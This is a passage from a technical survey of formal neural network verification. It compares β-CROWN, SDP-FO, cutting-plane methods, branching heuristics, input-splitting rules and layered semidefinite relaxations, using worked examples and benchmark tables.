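A child node reuses much of what its ancestors computed. Like De Palma and colleagues, Wang and colleagues compute the neuron bounds l and u only at the root, which helped on most of their networks. Each child then updates only the bounds of the neuron just split.

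A child can also start its ascent from its parent's α and β, since any admissible values give a valid bound. With a suitable β for the new split, the child's first bound is at least as high as the parent's last. Suppose the parent used the line αz for a neuron with coefficient 1. In the active child the exact line is z, and β = 1 − α turns it back into αz. In the inactive child the exact line is 0, and β = α turns it into αz. Both children can then start at the parent's bound. If the parent used the neuron's upper line instead, the child's exact line is already tighter with β = 0.

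On Base, Bunel and colleagues' linear-programming verifier averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per property, or about 2.3 seconds per branch. β-CROWN with the same branching rule averaged 226 seconds and 509,609 branches, or 0.44 milliseconds per branch. The effective time per node fell by a factor of about 5,000, although the two sets of figures come from different machines.

Wang and colleagues also ran β-CROWN on a single CPU core with a better branching rule. It averaged 7,886 branches and 249 seconds per property, against 208,018 branches and 118 seconds on the GPU. The GPU processed branches about 56 times faster but solved only one more of the 100 properties within the hour. Processing 56 times as many branches deepens a full binary tree by slightly less than six levels, and hard properties can easily need more than that. The GPU did solve the easier properties faster. If the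 averages count each timeout as a full hour, solved properties took about 110 seconds on the CPU and about 11 on the GPU.

### Why an interior-point solve does not batch

Batching linear bounds adds little time because a single backward pass uses only a small part of the GPU's capacity. For the network with five hidden layers in the previous section, a pass takes about 119,000 multiplications, and a modern GPU performs trillions of operations per second. One interior-point iteration on the corresponding SDP takes up to 2 × 10¹³ operations, which is enough to occupy the whole GPU, so batching SDPs would hardly reduce the effective time per node. Solvers that exploit sparsity or low rank need fewer operations, but each solve still takes many iterations.

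Interior-point methods are also harder to batch across nodes. Backward passes for different nodes use the same weight matrices, but an interior-point method must build and factorise a separate linear system for each node at every step, because the system depends on that node's current iterate. Nodes need different numbers of iterations too, so a batch takes as long as its slowest node.

Memory also limits how many nodes a card can process at once. The example from the previous section, with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 neurons, needs 0.9 gigabytes per node, so a 24-gigabyte card could hold at most 26. The card could factorise small SDPs, with a few dozen rows each, in batches, but SDPs in network verification are rarely that small unless the verifier breaks the problem up.

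Linear programming solvers have a similar difficulty. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, considered solving a linear program at each node solely to choose the next split. They rejected the idea because such solvers typically run on the CPU and are too slow to match a GPU processing thousands of subproblems.

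### The 2021 comparison with SDP-FO

First-order methods remove much of this obstacle. One of them is SDP-FO, the solver from *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, which was built to run on GPUs and similar hardware. It attaches a multiplier to each of the quadratic constraints that describe the ReLUs. For fixed multipliers, this leaves a quadratic function of all the activations, which the solver bounds using the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. It finds that eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Each product takes only forward and backward passes through the network, so the solver never stores the matrix.

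Like β-CROWN, SDP-FO gives a valid bound for any nonnegative multipliers, so the solver can stop at any step. But its bounds take longer to become useful. When Wang and colleagues plotted bounds against time for an MNIST network, SDP-FO's were so loose during the first three minutes that they fell outside the range of the plot. SDP-FO typically needed two to three hours to converge.

The comparison used seven convolutional networks from the SDP-FO paper, all trained for robustness to attacks. The input box had a half-width of 0.3 for the MNIST network and 2/255 for the six CIFAR-10 networks. The 88% verified accuracy reported for SDP-FO on MNIST was for a much smaller half-width of 0.1. SDP-FO took more than 20 hours per image on MNIST and more than 25 on CIFAR-10, because it solves a separate problem for each rival class.

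| Network | SDP-FO, verified accuracy | β-CROWN, verified accuracy | PGD upper bound | β-CROWN, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 43.4% | 70.5% | 76.5% | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 32.8% | 46.5% | 65.0% | 32.2 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | 39.6% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% | 5.6 |
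| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 39.6% | 41.5% | 53.0% | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 47.8% | 50.5% | 57.5% | 5.9 |

β-CROWN verified more images on every network and was at least 1,800 times faster per image. Some of the differences in accuracy are less certain than they look. Wang and colleagues tested 200 images but copied SDP-FO's accuracies from its own paper, and a figure such as 43.4% cannot come from 200 images, so the samples must differ. With 200 images the sampling error is about three percentage points, and the leads of 1.9 and 2.7 points on the two Mix networks are within it. The lead of 27 points on MNIST is not.

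In a second test, which avoids this problem, Wang and colleagues compared the bounds themselves for two of the networks on 100 random images, against the runner-up class only. For both networks, β-CROWN's bound was higher than SDP-FO's on all 100 images. β-CROWN ran for 3 minutes per image, while SDP-FO took 178 minutes on average.

On the MNIST network, the gain came from computing many loose bounds instead of one tight bound. A linear program with triangle relaxations and the best neuron bounds that Wang and colleagues could give it verified 14% of the images. A single semidefinite bound verified 43.4%, so its relaxation was much tighter. Branch-and-bound with linear bounds verified 70.5%, in a small fraction of the time the semidefinite bound took.

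That result reflects the solvers of 2020 and 2021. SDP-FO used a plain subgradient method, and its developers named faster first-order methods as promising future work. It solved each problem once and never branched, so the comparison does not show how semidefinite bounds would perform inside a tree. All the regions were boxes, where the triangle relaxation is at less of a disadvantage than on a ball. On the linear side, α,β-CROWN has since added several kinds of cuts and branching for nonlinearities other than the ReLU. CNN-B-Adv left the most room for such improvements, because β-CROWN found no proof and PGD found no attack for 18.5% of its images.

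### Constraints on groups of neurons

Tighter linear bounds face the same trade-off as semidefinite ones. Among the verifiers that Wang and colleagues compared on Base, one uses a linear relaxation tighter than the triangle and the same branching rule as one version of β-CROWN. It averaged 12,005 branches per property where β-CROWN needed 509,609, a factor of 42. But each branch took about 72 times as long, so it was slower overall, with 382 seconds against 226. (Its developers measured it on their own hardware.)

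Multi-neuron constraints tighten the relaxation by restricting several ReLUs at once. On the original two-neuron example, where the margin is 2.6 − y₁ − y₂, the box implies |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and therefore y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2. The triangles allow a sum of 3. A multiplier γ ≥ 0 brings the joint constraint into the pass just as β brings in a split:

margin ≥ 2.6 − y₁ − y₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂ − 2).

With γ = 1, the outputs cancel and the bound is 0.6, the true minimum. A single constraint replaces the five nodes that splitting needed.

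In MN-BaB, the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, the backward pass at each ReLU layer applies these constraints, then relaxes the individual neurons, and finally applies the split constraints. The ascent tunes α, β and γ together, and each constraint adds a multiplier to every node. On a residual network, the added constraints made bounding 33 times slower but cut the number of subproblems by two to three orders of magnitude (see the previous section). Ferrari and colleagues report certified accuracy gains of up to 28% on their most challenging networks.

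The multipliers also help to choose which neuron to split. A positive γ after the ascent indicates that its constraint is tightening the bound, so Ferrari and colleagues score each neuron by how strongly the active constraints depend on it. Standard scores don't account for the joint constraints, so using them may lead to splitting neurons whose relaxation error those constraints have already removed.

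### Cuts from an integer solver

GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a mixed-integer solver, which handles optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. The solver's formulation gives each unstable ReLU an indicator s that equals 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. If s may take any value between 0 and 1, this formulation is equivalent to the triangle relaxation. The solver tightens the relaxation by generating cuts that rule out some solutions with fractional s.

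GCP-CROWN extracts the cuts that a solver would normally use in its own linear programs and gives each one a multiplier in the backward pass. The cuts can involve the inputs, outputs and indicators of neurons in any layer, so they can express relationships that no triangle relaxation captures. All nodes can share one list of cuts, so they can still be processed in batches, but each cut adds some arithmetic to every pass.

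Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) report in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that cuts from an integer solver greatly improved verification on many problems, but that the method works only for small networks. On a large network, the solver may not return any cuts before the time limit.

### Cuts inferred from the search tree

Zhou and colleagues' own method, BICCOS, takes its cuts from the search itself, so its cuts remain available on networks too large for the integer solver. Suppose a node in which neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive gets a positive bound. No counterexample can have both neurons inactive, so the verifier may add

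s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

For a node with any set of splits, the cut requires at least one of the split neurons to be in the opposite state. Unlike an ordinary cut, it removes true behaviours of the network, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe, so a positive bound on what remains still completes the proof.

At first, this cut doesn't help in the tree that produced it, because every other open node differs from the verified one in at least one split and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS therefore strengthens the cut by removing neurons from it. If fixing neuron 3 as inactive is enough on its own to give a positive bound, the cut becomes s₃ ≥ 1, which fixes neuron 3 as active in every open node, including those where neuron 1 is active. A node with ten splits covers one in 1,024 combinations of its ten neurons' states. If four of those splits suffice, the strengthened cut rules out one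 in 16. The verifier uses influence scores to choose neurons that it can probably remove.

Before the main search, BICCOS also grows many shallow trees, each starting with different neurons, and collects cuts from all of them. In the two-neuron example, splitting neuron 1 in one tree gives a bound of 0.6 in the inactive case, which yields the cut s₁ ≥ 1. Splitting neuron 2 in another tree yields s₂ ≥ 1 in the same way. With both cuts, both neurons are active and the margin is 2.6 − 2x₁, which has a minimum of 0.6. Neither tree alone would have proved the property after one split.

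Zhou and colleagues had to extend GCP-CROWN's bounding procedure to use these cuts, because a split turns an indicator into a constant and the original formulation did not allow for that. Rewriting the cuts for each node would have taken a lot of computation, so they added terms for the split neurons to the backward pass, which lets all nodes use the same cuts. They report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful cuts in a run and can use them on networks for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet image datasets. GCP-CROWN's solver-generated cuts do not scale to these networks.

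### Clipping the input region

Clip-and-Verify uses linear constraints, such as the bound on the margin, to shrink the region that a node has to cover. In the two-neuron example, the first backward pass gave margin ≥ 0.6 − x₁. The bound is positive wherever x₁ < 0.6, so only inputs with x₁ between 0.6 and 1 still need a proof.

On this smaller box both neurons range from −0.4 to 2 instead of −2 to 2, and their upper lines become (z + 0.4)/1.2. A second backward pass gives

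margin ≥ 2.6 − (2x₁ + 0.8)/1.2,

which is at least 0.27 for x₁ ≤ 1. Two passes and no splits have proved the property, and the bound on the part that remained is even higher than the 0.19 that the SDP gave for the full box.

A node's splits give further constraints. A split in the first layer is a linear inequality on the inputs, and for a deeper neuron the backward pass gives linear bounds that can be used in the same way. To clip the range of one input coordinate, the verifier sets the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, then computes which values of this coordinate still satisfy it. This takes a few operations per coordinate and is easy to batch.

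Clipping a box this way is much less effective when there are many inputs. If d coordinates influence the linear function equally, an inequality can clip a coordinate only if less than 1/d of the function's range satisfies it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is about 0.03%. The verifier can still use the same inequality to improve the bounds of hidden neurons directly, by giving it a multiplier in the pass that computes l and u. Clip-and-Verify does this too. Narrower neuron bounds shrink the triangles throughout the node, which partly makes up for reusing the root's bounds.

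### Choosing better splits

The choice of split affects the number of nodes but adds little computation to each bound. BaBSR, a fast score from Bunel and colleagues, estimates how much each split would raise the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the top few candidates from BaBSR, bounds their children with a fast pass and keeps the split with the best bounds. On Base, replacing BaBSR with FSB cut β-CROWN's average number of branches from 509,609 to 208,018 and its time from 226 to 118 seconds.

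Li and colleagues propose a score, called DRG, that uses the point where the proof fails. When a node's bound is negative, the input that minimises the linear bound is available without extra computation. A neuron's score is the gap between its upper line and the real ReLU at that input, multiplied by the size of the neuron's coefficient. Suppose one neuron has range −2 to 18 and its input is 8 at that point, while another has range −4 to 4 and its input is 0. The first has a much wider range, but its gap is 1 and the second's is 2, so the verifier should split the second if their coefficients are equal.

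DRG ignores neurons with positive coefficients. Their error comes from the lower line, which the ascent on α can adjust, whereas only a split can change the upper line. When Li and colleagues also counted the lower-line errors, the average number of branches on Base rose from 578 to 43,855 over the properties that both versions solved.

They built the score into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR and FSB on four networks. The table shows the mean number of branches per property, with the mean time in brackets (seconds).

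| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (9.8) | 8 (7.1) | 6 (10.3) |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (25.2) | 52,884 (30.9) | 19,768 (19.6) |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (40.7) | 48,757 (29.4) | 34,936 (26.1) |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (8.5) | 996 (9.6) | 651 (8.4) |

FSB still gave the smallest trees on every network, and DRG was faster than FSB only on Deep. On Wide, DRG did better than BaBSR on most properties but much worse on a few hard ones, which raised its mean.

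Typical trees are far smaller than these means. With DRG, the median number of branches was 0 on Deep and ConvBig, 4 on Wide and 50 on Base. A tighter bound that takes 1,000 times as long per node could not save time on a property that needs 50 branches, even if it proved the property at the root. It could save time only on the small share of properties whose trees have many thousands of nodes.

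## Splitting the input region under linear and semidefinite bounds

Besides fixing the states of neurons, as in the previous section, a verifier can cut the input region into parts and bound each part separately. The best place to cut depends on the relaxation. Anderson, Ma and colleagues proposed a way to place the cut for the linear relaxation in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification* (2020) and extended it to the semidefinite relaxation in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021). The journal version, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2025), adds a rule for deep networks.

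### Why a partition cannot loosen a bound

A partition divides the region 𝒳 into parts that together cover it. The verifier solves the relaxation on each part and, as in branch-and-bound, keeps the smallest bound, which is valid for the whole region.

Splitting the input region cannot lower the bound, because each part's relaxation is a subset of the original relaxation. In the linear case, each neuron's interval [l, u] on a part lies within its original interval. The top edge of the triangle relaxation joins the points on the ReLU graph at l and u, so the new edge lies on or below the old one. In the semidefinite case, the relaxation represents each input as a vector inside a ball whose diameter runs from l·e to u·e, where e is the unit vector for the constant 1. A narrower interval gives a smaller ball inside the old one. Anderson and colleagues prove both results for one hidden layer and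 note that they carry over to deeper networks.

The guarantee applies to the relaxation's exact optimum. In the previous section, a backward pass without β gave a bound of −0.7 on one side of a split, worse than the unsplit problem's bound of 0.3, because the pass ignored the split. Even with exact solutions, a badly placed split may not improve the bound.

### Cutting along activation boundaries

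A first-layer neuron switches between inactive and active where its pre-activation z equals zero, which is a hyperplane in the input space. Its ReLU is linear on each side, so splitting the input region along this hyperplane removes the neuron's triangle relaxation. This is the same as a ReLU split on that neuron.

In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, splitting the input region along all n activation boundaries makes the linear relaxation exact. In the two-neuron example with margin 2.6 − y₁ − y₂, the boundaries are the diagonals of the input square and divide it into four triangles. The linear programs on these triangles give 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 2.6, and the smallest of these is the true minimum over the square.

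With n boundaries, the input region can split into up to 2ⁿ parts, but the number is much smaller when there are few inputs. A hundred lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, while a hundred boundaries in a space of 100 or more dimensions can produce 2¹⁰⁰. The boundaries of deeper neurons bend wherever an earlier neuron switches, so flat cuts cannot match them.

A practical verifier can make only a few of these cuts. Anderson and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of first-layer neurons of a given size is NP-hard. They start from the known hard problem of choosing K sets from a collection so that their union is as small as possible. Their three-layer network has one first-layer neuron per set and one second-layer neuron per element. Each element in the union of the unsplit neurons' sets adds 1/16 to the error, so the best neurons to leave unsplit are those whose sets have the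 smallest union. The problem is hard because many neurons must be chosen at once; a verifier can find the best single neuron by solving two linear programs per candidate.

That is still slow, so they use a score that needs only the neuron bounds. If a neuron has coefficient −c in the margin, with c > 0, its score is

c · u|l|/(u − l),

and the verifier splits the neuron with the highest score. Neurons with positive coefficients score zero. The fraction is the height of the triangle's top edge at z = 0, where the edge is furthest from the real ReLU. For the two neurons that illustrated DRG in the previous section, with ranges −2 to 18 and −4 to 4, the heights are 1.8 and 2, against DRG gaps of 1 and 2.

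Anderson and colleagues derive this score by minimising an upper bound on the relaxation gap, but the derivation has a flaw. Their theorem actually gives the score

c · |l|/(u − l) · (u − min(s, u)),

where s is the diameter of the region times a norm of the neuron's weights. They obtain the simpler score by treating s as negligible. But s is at least u − l, because it limits how far the neuron's input can move within the region, and for a box the two are equal. An unstable neuron has l < 0, so s exceeds u, the last bracket is zero, and every neuron gets the same score. This happens whenever l and u are exact, which the theorem assumes. The simpler score is still a sensible measure of the triangle's error, but the case for it rests on experiments.

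### Cutting coordinates for the semidefinite relaxation

The SDP relaxation is exact when its matrix has rank one, which in the vector picture means that every vector lies along e. Anderson and colleagues measure how far the input vectors are from this by

g = Σᵢ (|xᵢ|² − (e·xᵢ)²),

which adds up the squared distances of the input vectors from the line through e. They present g = 0 as a necessary condition for rank one and leave out a similar condition on the neuron outputs. Nothing is lost by this. If the input vectors all lie along e, so does the vector for each first-layer z, and the ReLU constraints then allow only y = max(z, 0).

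If an input lies between l and u, its vector lies in a ball of radius (u − l)/2 centred on the line, so its squared distance from the line is at most (u − l)²/4. Summing these limits over the input coordinates gives a worst-case bound on g, in which each coordinate contributes a quarter of the square of its widest interval in any part. If the verifier cuts a single coordinate into p parts, equal parts minimise this bound, because any other division leaves at least one part wider than 1/p of the original interval.

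Halving one side of a box with d equal sides lowers the worst-case bound by a fraction of 3/(4d). The reduction is 15% for 5 inputs, 0.75% for 100 and about 0.02% for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image.

To choose which coordinate to split, Anderson and colleagues bound the relaxation gap. They first rescale the network, without loss of generality, so that the absolute weights into each neuron add up to 1. The constraint y² = yz then limits y² to the largest product |xₖy|, which is at most (xₖ² + y²)/2 in any positive semidefinite matrix. No output can therefore exceed q, the largest absolute value any input coordinate can take, so a neuron with coefficient −c in the margin adds at most cq to the gap. Neurons with positive coefficients add terms that shrink with the region, and Anderson and colleagues leave these terms out of their rule, which halves the range of the coordinate with the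 largest max(|l|, |u|).

The guarantee for this rule is weak. The cut lowers q on only one half, and only if no other coordinate also reaches q. The other half keeps the old q, so the worse of the two bounds does not improve. The rule also selects inputs by their size rather than by the width of their intervals. Given one input between 9 and 10 and another between −3 and 3, it cuts the first, although the second contributes 36 times as much to the bound on g. For a box with the same half-width in every coordinate around an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, it cuts the brightest pixel, whatever the network's weights.

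In the two-neuron example, both inputs range from −1 to 1, so the rule ranks them equally. In the SDP's root solution, the vector for x₁ equals e and the vector for x₂ is perpendicular to e. Halving the range of x₁ leaves the bound at 0.19, because that solution is still feasible where x₁ ≥ 0. Halving the range of x₂ raises the bound to about 0.41 on both halves. A rule that measured each vector's distance from the line along e at this solution would have picked x₂. Lan and colleagues later tightened the SDP relaxation with linear constraints based on eigenvectors and combined it with branch-and-bound.

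Most of the theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer:

| Result | Layers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A partition cannot loosen the linear or SDP bound | Proved for one hidden layer, extends to more | Relaxations solved exactly |
| Cutting at every activation boundary makes the linear bound exact | One hidden layer | Up to 2ⁿ parts |
| Choosing the best set of neurons to split is NP-hard | Several layers | Only first-layer neurons are candidates |
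| Score for choosing a neuron | One hidden layer | Exact neuron bounds |
| Equal parts are best for the SDP | One hidden layer | Cuts along one coordinate; minimises the bound on g |
| Rule for choosing the SDP's coordinate | One hidden layer | Rescaled weights; small region; interval not symmetric about zero |

### Tests on networks with one hidden layer

Anderson and colleagues compared their linear rule with FSB on classifiers with one hidden layer, which they trained on the Wisconsin breast cancer data (30 inputs), MNIST (784 inputs) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs). For each network, they took 15 test inputs and tried several box sizes and numbers of splits.

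Their rule certified at least as many inputs as FSB in every setting. The largest gains were about 10 percentage points on the breast cancer data and about 20 points, or three of 15 inputs, on each image dataset. On the breast cancer network, the SDP with splits certified up to about 20 points more than either linear method. Splitting increased the share that the SDP certified, so its root bound was not already exact. They did not run the SDP on the image networks.

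The published procedure can declare a property proved when part of the input region has not been verified. After each cut, it continues with the half whose bound is lower and never returns to the other. It reports success when both halves of the latest cut have positive bounds. Suppose the first cut gives bounds of −3 and −2. The procedure splits the half with −3, and if both new bounds are positive, it declares the property proved, although the half with −2 has not been verified. Anderson and colleagues state that they used this procedure for their simulations. If their code follows it literally, some of the inputs counted as certified in these tests may not have a valid proof.

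### More inputs

Two further tests used random networks. One varied the number of inputs from 5 to 100, with a layer of 100 neurons, five outputs and a box of half-width 0.5. For each number of inputs, Anderson and colleagues generated one network with normally distributed weights and one with uniformly distributed weights. They computed each bound with and without a single split.

The table gives results for the normal weights. Its values are upper bounds on the negative of the margin, so smaller values are tighter, and only a negative value would prove a property.

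| Inputs | Linear bound, unsplit | Linear bound, split | Gain | SDP bound, unsplit | SDP bound, split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126.93 | 117.92 | 7.10% | 16.82 | 14.83 | 11.85% |
| 10 | 187.57 | 176.19 | 6.07% | 33.62 | 32.96 | 1.98% |
| 20 | 386.49 | 364.53 | 5.68% | 54.02 | 54.01 | 0.02% |
| 40 | 874.70 | 864.56 | 1.16% | 104.90 | 104.38 | 0.49% |
| 80 | 1,591.41 | 1,496.23 | 5.98% | 310.37 | 310.31 | 0.02% |
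| 100 | 2,184.94 | 2,175.87 | 0.42% | 383.63 | 383.50 | 0.03% |

The SDP's gain almost disappeared by 20 inputs. With uniform weights, it was 3.44% at 5 inputs, 5.47% at 10, and about 1% or less after that. The linear gain was between 5% and 10% for seven of the twelve networks and below 3.4% for the other five, although Anderson and colleagues describe it as fairly constant within the higher range.

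If the property held and every further split gained as much as the first, the SDP would need nine levels of splits with 5 inputs. That is 1,023 nodes, which would take about half an hour at 1.7 seconds each. With 100 inputs, each split would gain 0.13, and the tree would need nearly 3,000 levels.

Anderson and colleagues recommend the linear relaxation with splits for shallow, wide networks, because splitting still helps there and the SDP becomes too slow. The SDP's slowness is a good reason, but the gains from splitting would not justify the recommendation on their own. For a single bound, changing the relaxation helped far more than splitting. At 100 inputs, the unsplit SDP returned a bound of 384 in 5 seconds, while the linear relaxation with a split returned 2,176 in 1.8 seconds.

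The percentages also measure the gain relative to the bound rather than the relaxation gap, because the true minimum is unknown. If the SDP bound at 100 inputs was already close to that minimum, no split could have improved it much. The linear relaxation also split the region along a neuron's boundary, which can depend on all the inputs, while the SDP split it along one coordinate. Some of the difference may therefore come from the type of split, and testing the SDP with ReLU splits would have separated this effect from that of the relaxation.

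### More layers

The other test kept 5 inputs and 5 outputs and varied the number of hidden layers from one to six, with 10 neurons in each and normally distributed weights.

| Hidden layers | Linear bound, unsplit | Gain from one split | SDP bound, unsplit | Gain from one split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.16 | 30.79% | 4.70 | 1.12% |
| 2 | 46.29 | 3.03% | 2.42 | 19.94% |
| 3 | 626.96 | 0.00% | 36.29 | 5.31% |
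| 4 | 5,229.32 | 0.00% | 179.79 | 6.93% |
| 5 | 37,625.91 | 0.00% | 628.78 | 10.68% |
| 6 | 326,743.55 | 0.00% | 3,245.41 | 6.00% |

At six layers, the linear bound is about 100 times looser than the SDP bound. Relaxing each neuron separately lets the error grow from layer to layer, and removing one triangle relaxation out of dozens hardly changes the result. A smaller input box, by contrast, tightens the SDP bound at every depth. Anderson and colleagues therefore recommend the SDP with splits for deep but narrow networks.

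The recommendation is reasonable for networks like these, with few inputs and few neurons. The SDP took only 1.2 seconds at six layers because its matrix had fewer than 80 rows. Its gain persisted at every depth partly because the input had only five coordinates and one cut always halved the range of one of them. The test cannot show whether the gain would persist in deep networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers.

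### Why coordinate cuts fail on images

The same arithmetic applies to any relaxation that depends on neuron bounds. If d inputs have equal weight in a first-layer neuron, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by a fraction 1/(2d). That is 10% for 5 inputs and 0.016% for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. Halving every input's range once creates 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but for a CIFAR-10 image the number of boxes has 925 digits. Input splits therefore suit networks with few inputs, where a few rounds of halving shrink the whole region.

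### The multi-layer linear rule

The linear score needs a coefficient for each neuron, and a hidden neuron several layers from the output has no obvious one. Anderson and colleagues use a heuristic, which no theorem supports, that treats each hidden layer as if it were the output. They run the unperturbed image through the network, find the two most active neurons in the layer, and use the difference between them in place of the output margin. The score is then the same triangle height as before.

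The published heuristic gives a nonzero score to at most one neuron per layer, the runner-up, because every other neuron has a coefficient of 1 or 0 in the stand-in margin. It ignores the weights of later layers, and once the verifier has split all the runners-up, the remaining neurons all have the same score. The depth test used the same heuristic to choose its splits, so the zero gains there may be due to poor splits as well as the weakness of the linear relaxation.

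To test the heuristic on large networks, Anderson and colleagues added it to α,β-CROWN and compared it with k-FSB, a variant of FSB, on two CIFAR-10 benchmarks. One uses a residual network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the other uses a network with two of each.

| Benchmark | Rule | Inputs certified | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | Multi-layer heuristic | 30 of 56 | 57.0 |
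| Residual network | k-FSB | 30 of 56 | 53.1 |
| Four-layer network | Multi-layer heuristic | 60 of 72 | 28.4 |
| Four-layer network | k-FSB | 61 of 72 | 33.1 |

The two rules are effectively tied, so the advantage over FSB on one-layer networks did not carry over. These runs used α,β-CROWN's linear bounds and no semidefinite ones. Anderson and colleagues tested branching with the SDP only on the breast cancer network and the small random networks.

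## Adding linear cuts to a semidefinite relaxation

In Anderson and colleagues' tests, a single input split hardly improved the SDP bound once the network had 20 or more inputs. A verifier can instead tighten the relaxation with cuts at the root, before it branches. The cuts in this section are linear constraints on the entries of the semidefinite matrix.

### LayerSDP

In 2021, Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues introduced LayerSDP in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. They started from the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, added the upper inequality of the triangle relaxation as a cut, and replaced the single large matrix with one smaller matrix per pair of adjacent layers.

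Without the cut, the SDP can be looser than the triangle for a single unstable neuron, as in the earlier example with z between −1 and 3. In general, at z = 0 the SDP allows y to reach √(|l|u)/2, half the geometric mean of |l| and u, while the triangle allows |l|u/(|l| + u), half their harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is never the larger of the two, and they agree only when |l| = u. (If the program also bounds y itself, the difference at z = 0 disappears when |l| > u.)

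The SDP can be loose even for neurons that need no relaxation. If z lies between 0 and 1, the neuron is always active, yet at z = 0.25 the SDP allows y = 0.375. If z lies between −4 and 0, the neuron is always inactive, but at z = −1 the SDP allows y = 0.5 unless it has a separate bound on y. The triangle inequality is exact in both cases.

Because of these errors, the plain SDP verified fewer images than the triangle linear program on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, at box half-widths of 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04. It also took longer. LayerSDP's bound is never below that of the plain SDP or the triangle linear program.

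The second change works because the constraints only multiply outputs within one layer or between adjacent layers. The matrix Pᵢ therefore only needs the products among 1, the outputs of layer i and the outputs of layer i + 1. Layer i + 1 also appears in the next matrix, and consistency constraints force the two copies of its entries to be equal.

This decomposition does not loosen the bound. Each matrix is a table of dot products between vectors. If two matrices contain the same dot products within the layer they share, a rotation can align their copies of that layer's vectors. Repeating this for each pair puts all the vectors in one space, and their dot products form a valid matrix for the whole network.

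For a network with 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the original SDP has 2,785 constraints and a single matrix of 1,285 rows. LayerSDP replaces that matrix with one of 885 rows and four of 201, but adds 5,150 equations for each shared layer, 20,600 in total, to keep the matrices consistent. Batten and colleagues therefore used a routine that merges some of the small matrices again when this makes the problem faster to solve.

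FastSDP is a faster version whose matrices must agree on the values of the shared neurons but not on their products. On this network it took 31 seconds per image instead of 545, but it verified 24% of the images instead of 75%. The triangle linear program verified 21%, so most of the SDP's advantage over it on this network came from requiring the matrices to agree on the products.

The triangle cuts also reduce computation, because they force the output of every inactive neuron to zero, so its row can be removed. On a network with one hidden layer, Batten and colleagues measured 12 seconds per image for LayerSDP and 2,453 for the original SDP. The decomposition cannot explain this speedup, because such a network has only one pair of layers. It must come from removing inactive neurons and from translating the problem better for the solver. On the deeper networks, LayerSDP was between 4 and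 25 times faster.

### Multiplying two inequalities

LayerSDP still left a large gap on deep networks. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* (2022), Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio narrowed this gap with the reformulation-linearisation technique (RLT), which multiplies pairs of valid inequalities. They called their relaxation RLT-SDP.

For a neuron with inputs a and b, each between 0 and 1, and output y = max(a + b − 1, 0), the true output at a = 0.75 and b = 0.25 is 0. The triangle relaxation allows y up to 0.5 at this input, and the SDP allows up to 0.43. No convex relaxation can bring this bound below 0.25, because the point (a, b, y) = (0.75, 0.25, 0.25) is a weighted average of the neuron's true input-output points at (a, b) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

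Every true behaviour satisfies y ≥ 0 and 1 − a ≥ 0. The product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative, so

y(1 − a) ≥ 0, or y − ya ≥ 0.

The matrix has an entry for y and an entry for the product ya. Writing them as P[y] and P[ya] gives the linear constraint

P[ya] ≤ P[y].

In the SDP's solution with y = 0.43, the entry for ya is 0.51, which violates the cut. Adding the cut lowers the largest possible y to 0.375.

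RLT-SDP multiplies the bounds on a layer's inputs by the bounds on its outputs in this way. It also multiplies each neuron's triangle inequality by the output of another neuron in the same layer. For a layer with n inputs and m neurons, this gives 3nm cuts between the layers and 2m(m − 1) within the layer, plus some for products of the network's own inputs. There would be about 1.07 million cuts for the network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, far more than an interior-point solver can handle comfortably.

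Lan and colleagues therefore use only the cuts between layers and add them in portions. Products within a layer are harder to rank because no single weight indicates which ones matter. For each neuron, the algorithm sorts the inputs by the absolute value of their weights, since inputs with large weights affect the neuron's output most. It adds the cuts for the top 10% of inputs and solves the SDP. If the bound is still negative, it raises the share to 20% and solves again. Adding cuts never lowers the bound. At 20%, the example network has about 71,000 cuts.

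They chose 20% after tests on small random networks with two inputs. The first fifth of the cuts brought most of the improvement, and each later portion tightened the bound less and added more time than the one before. The cuts helped more in deeper networks. In shallow networks they may not help at all, because the SDP can already be exact without them. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) study conditions under which this holds for a single-layer network in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*.

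### A product that RLT-SDP leaves out

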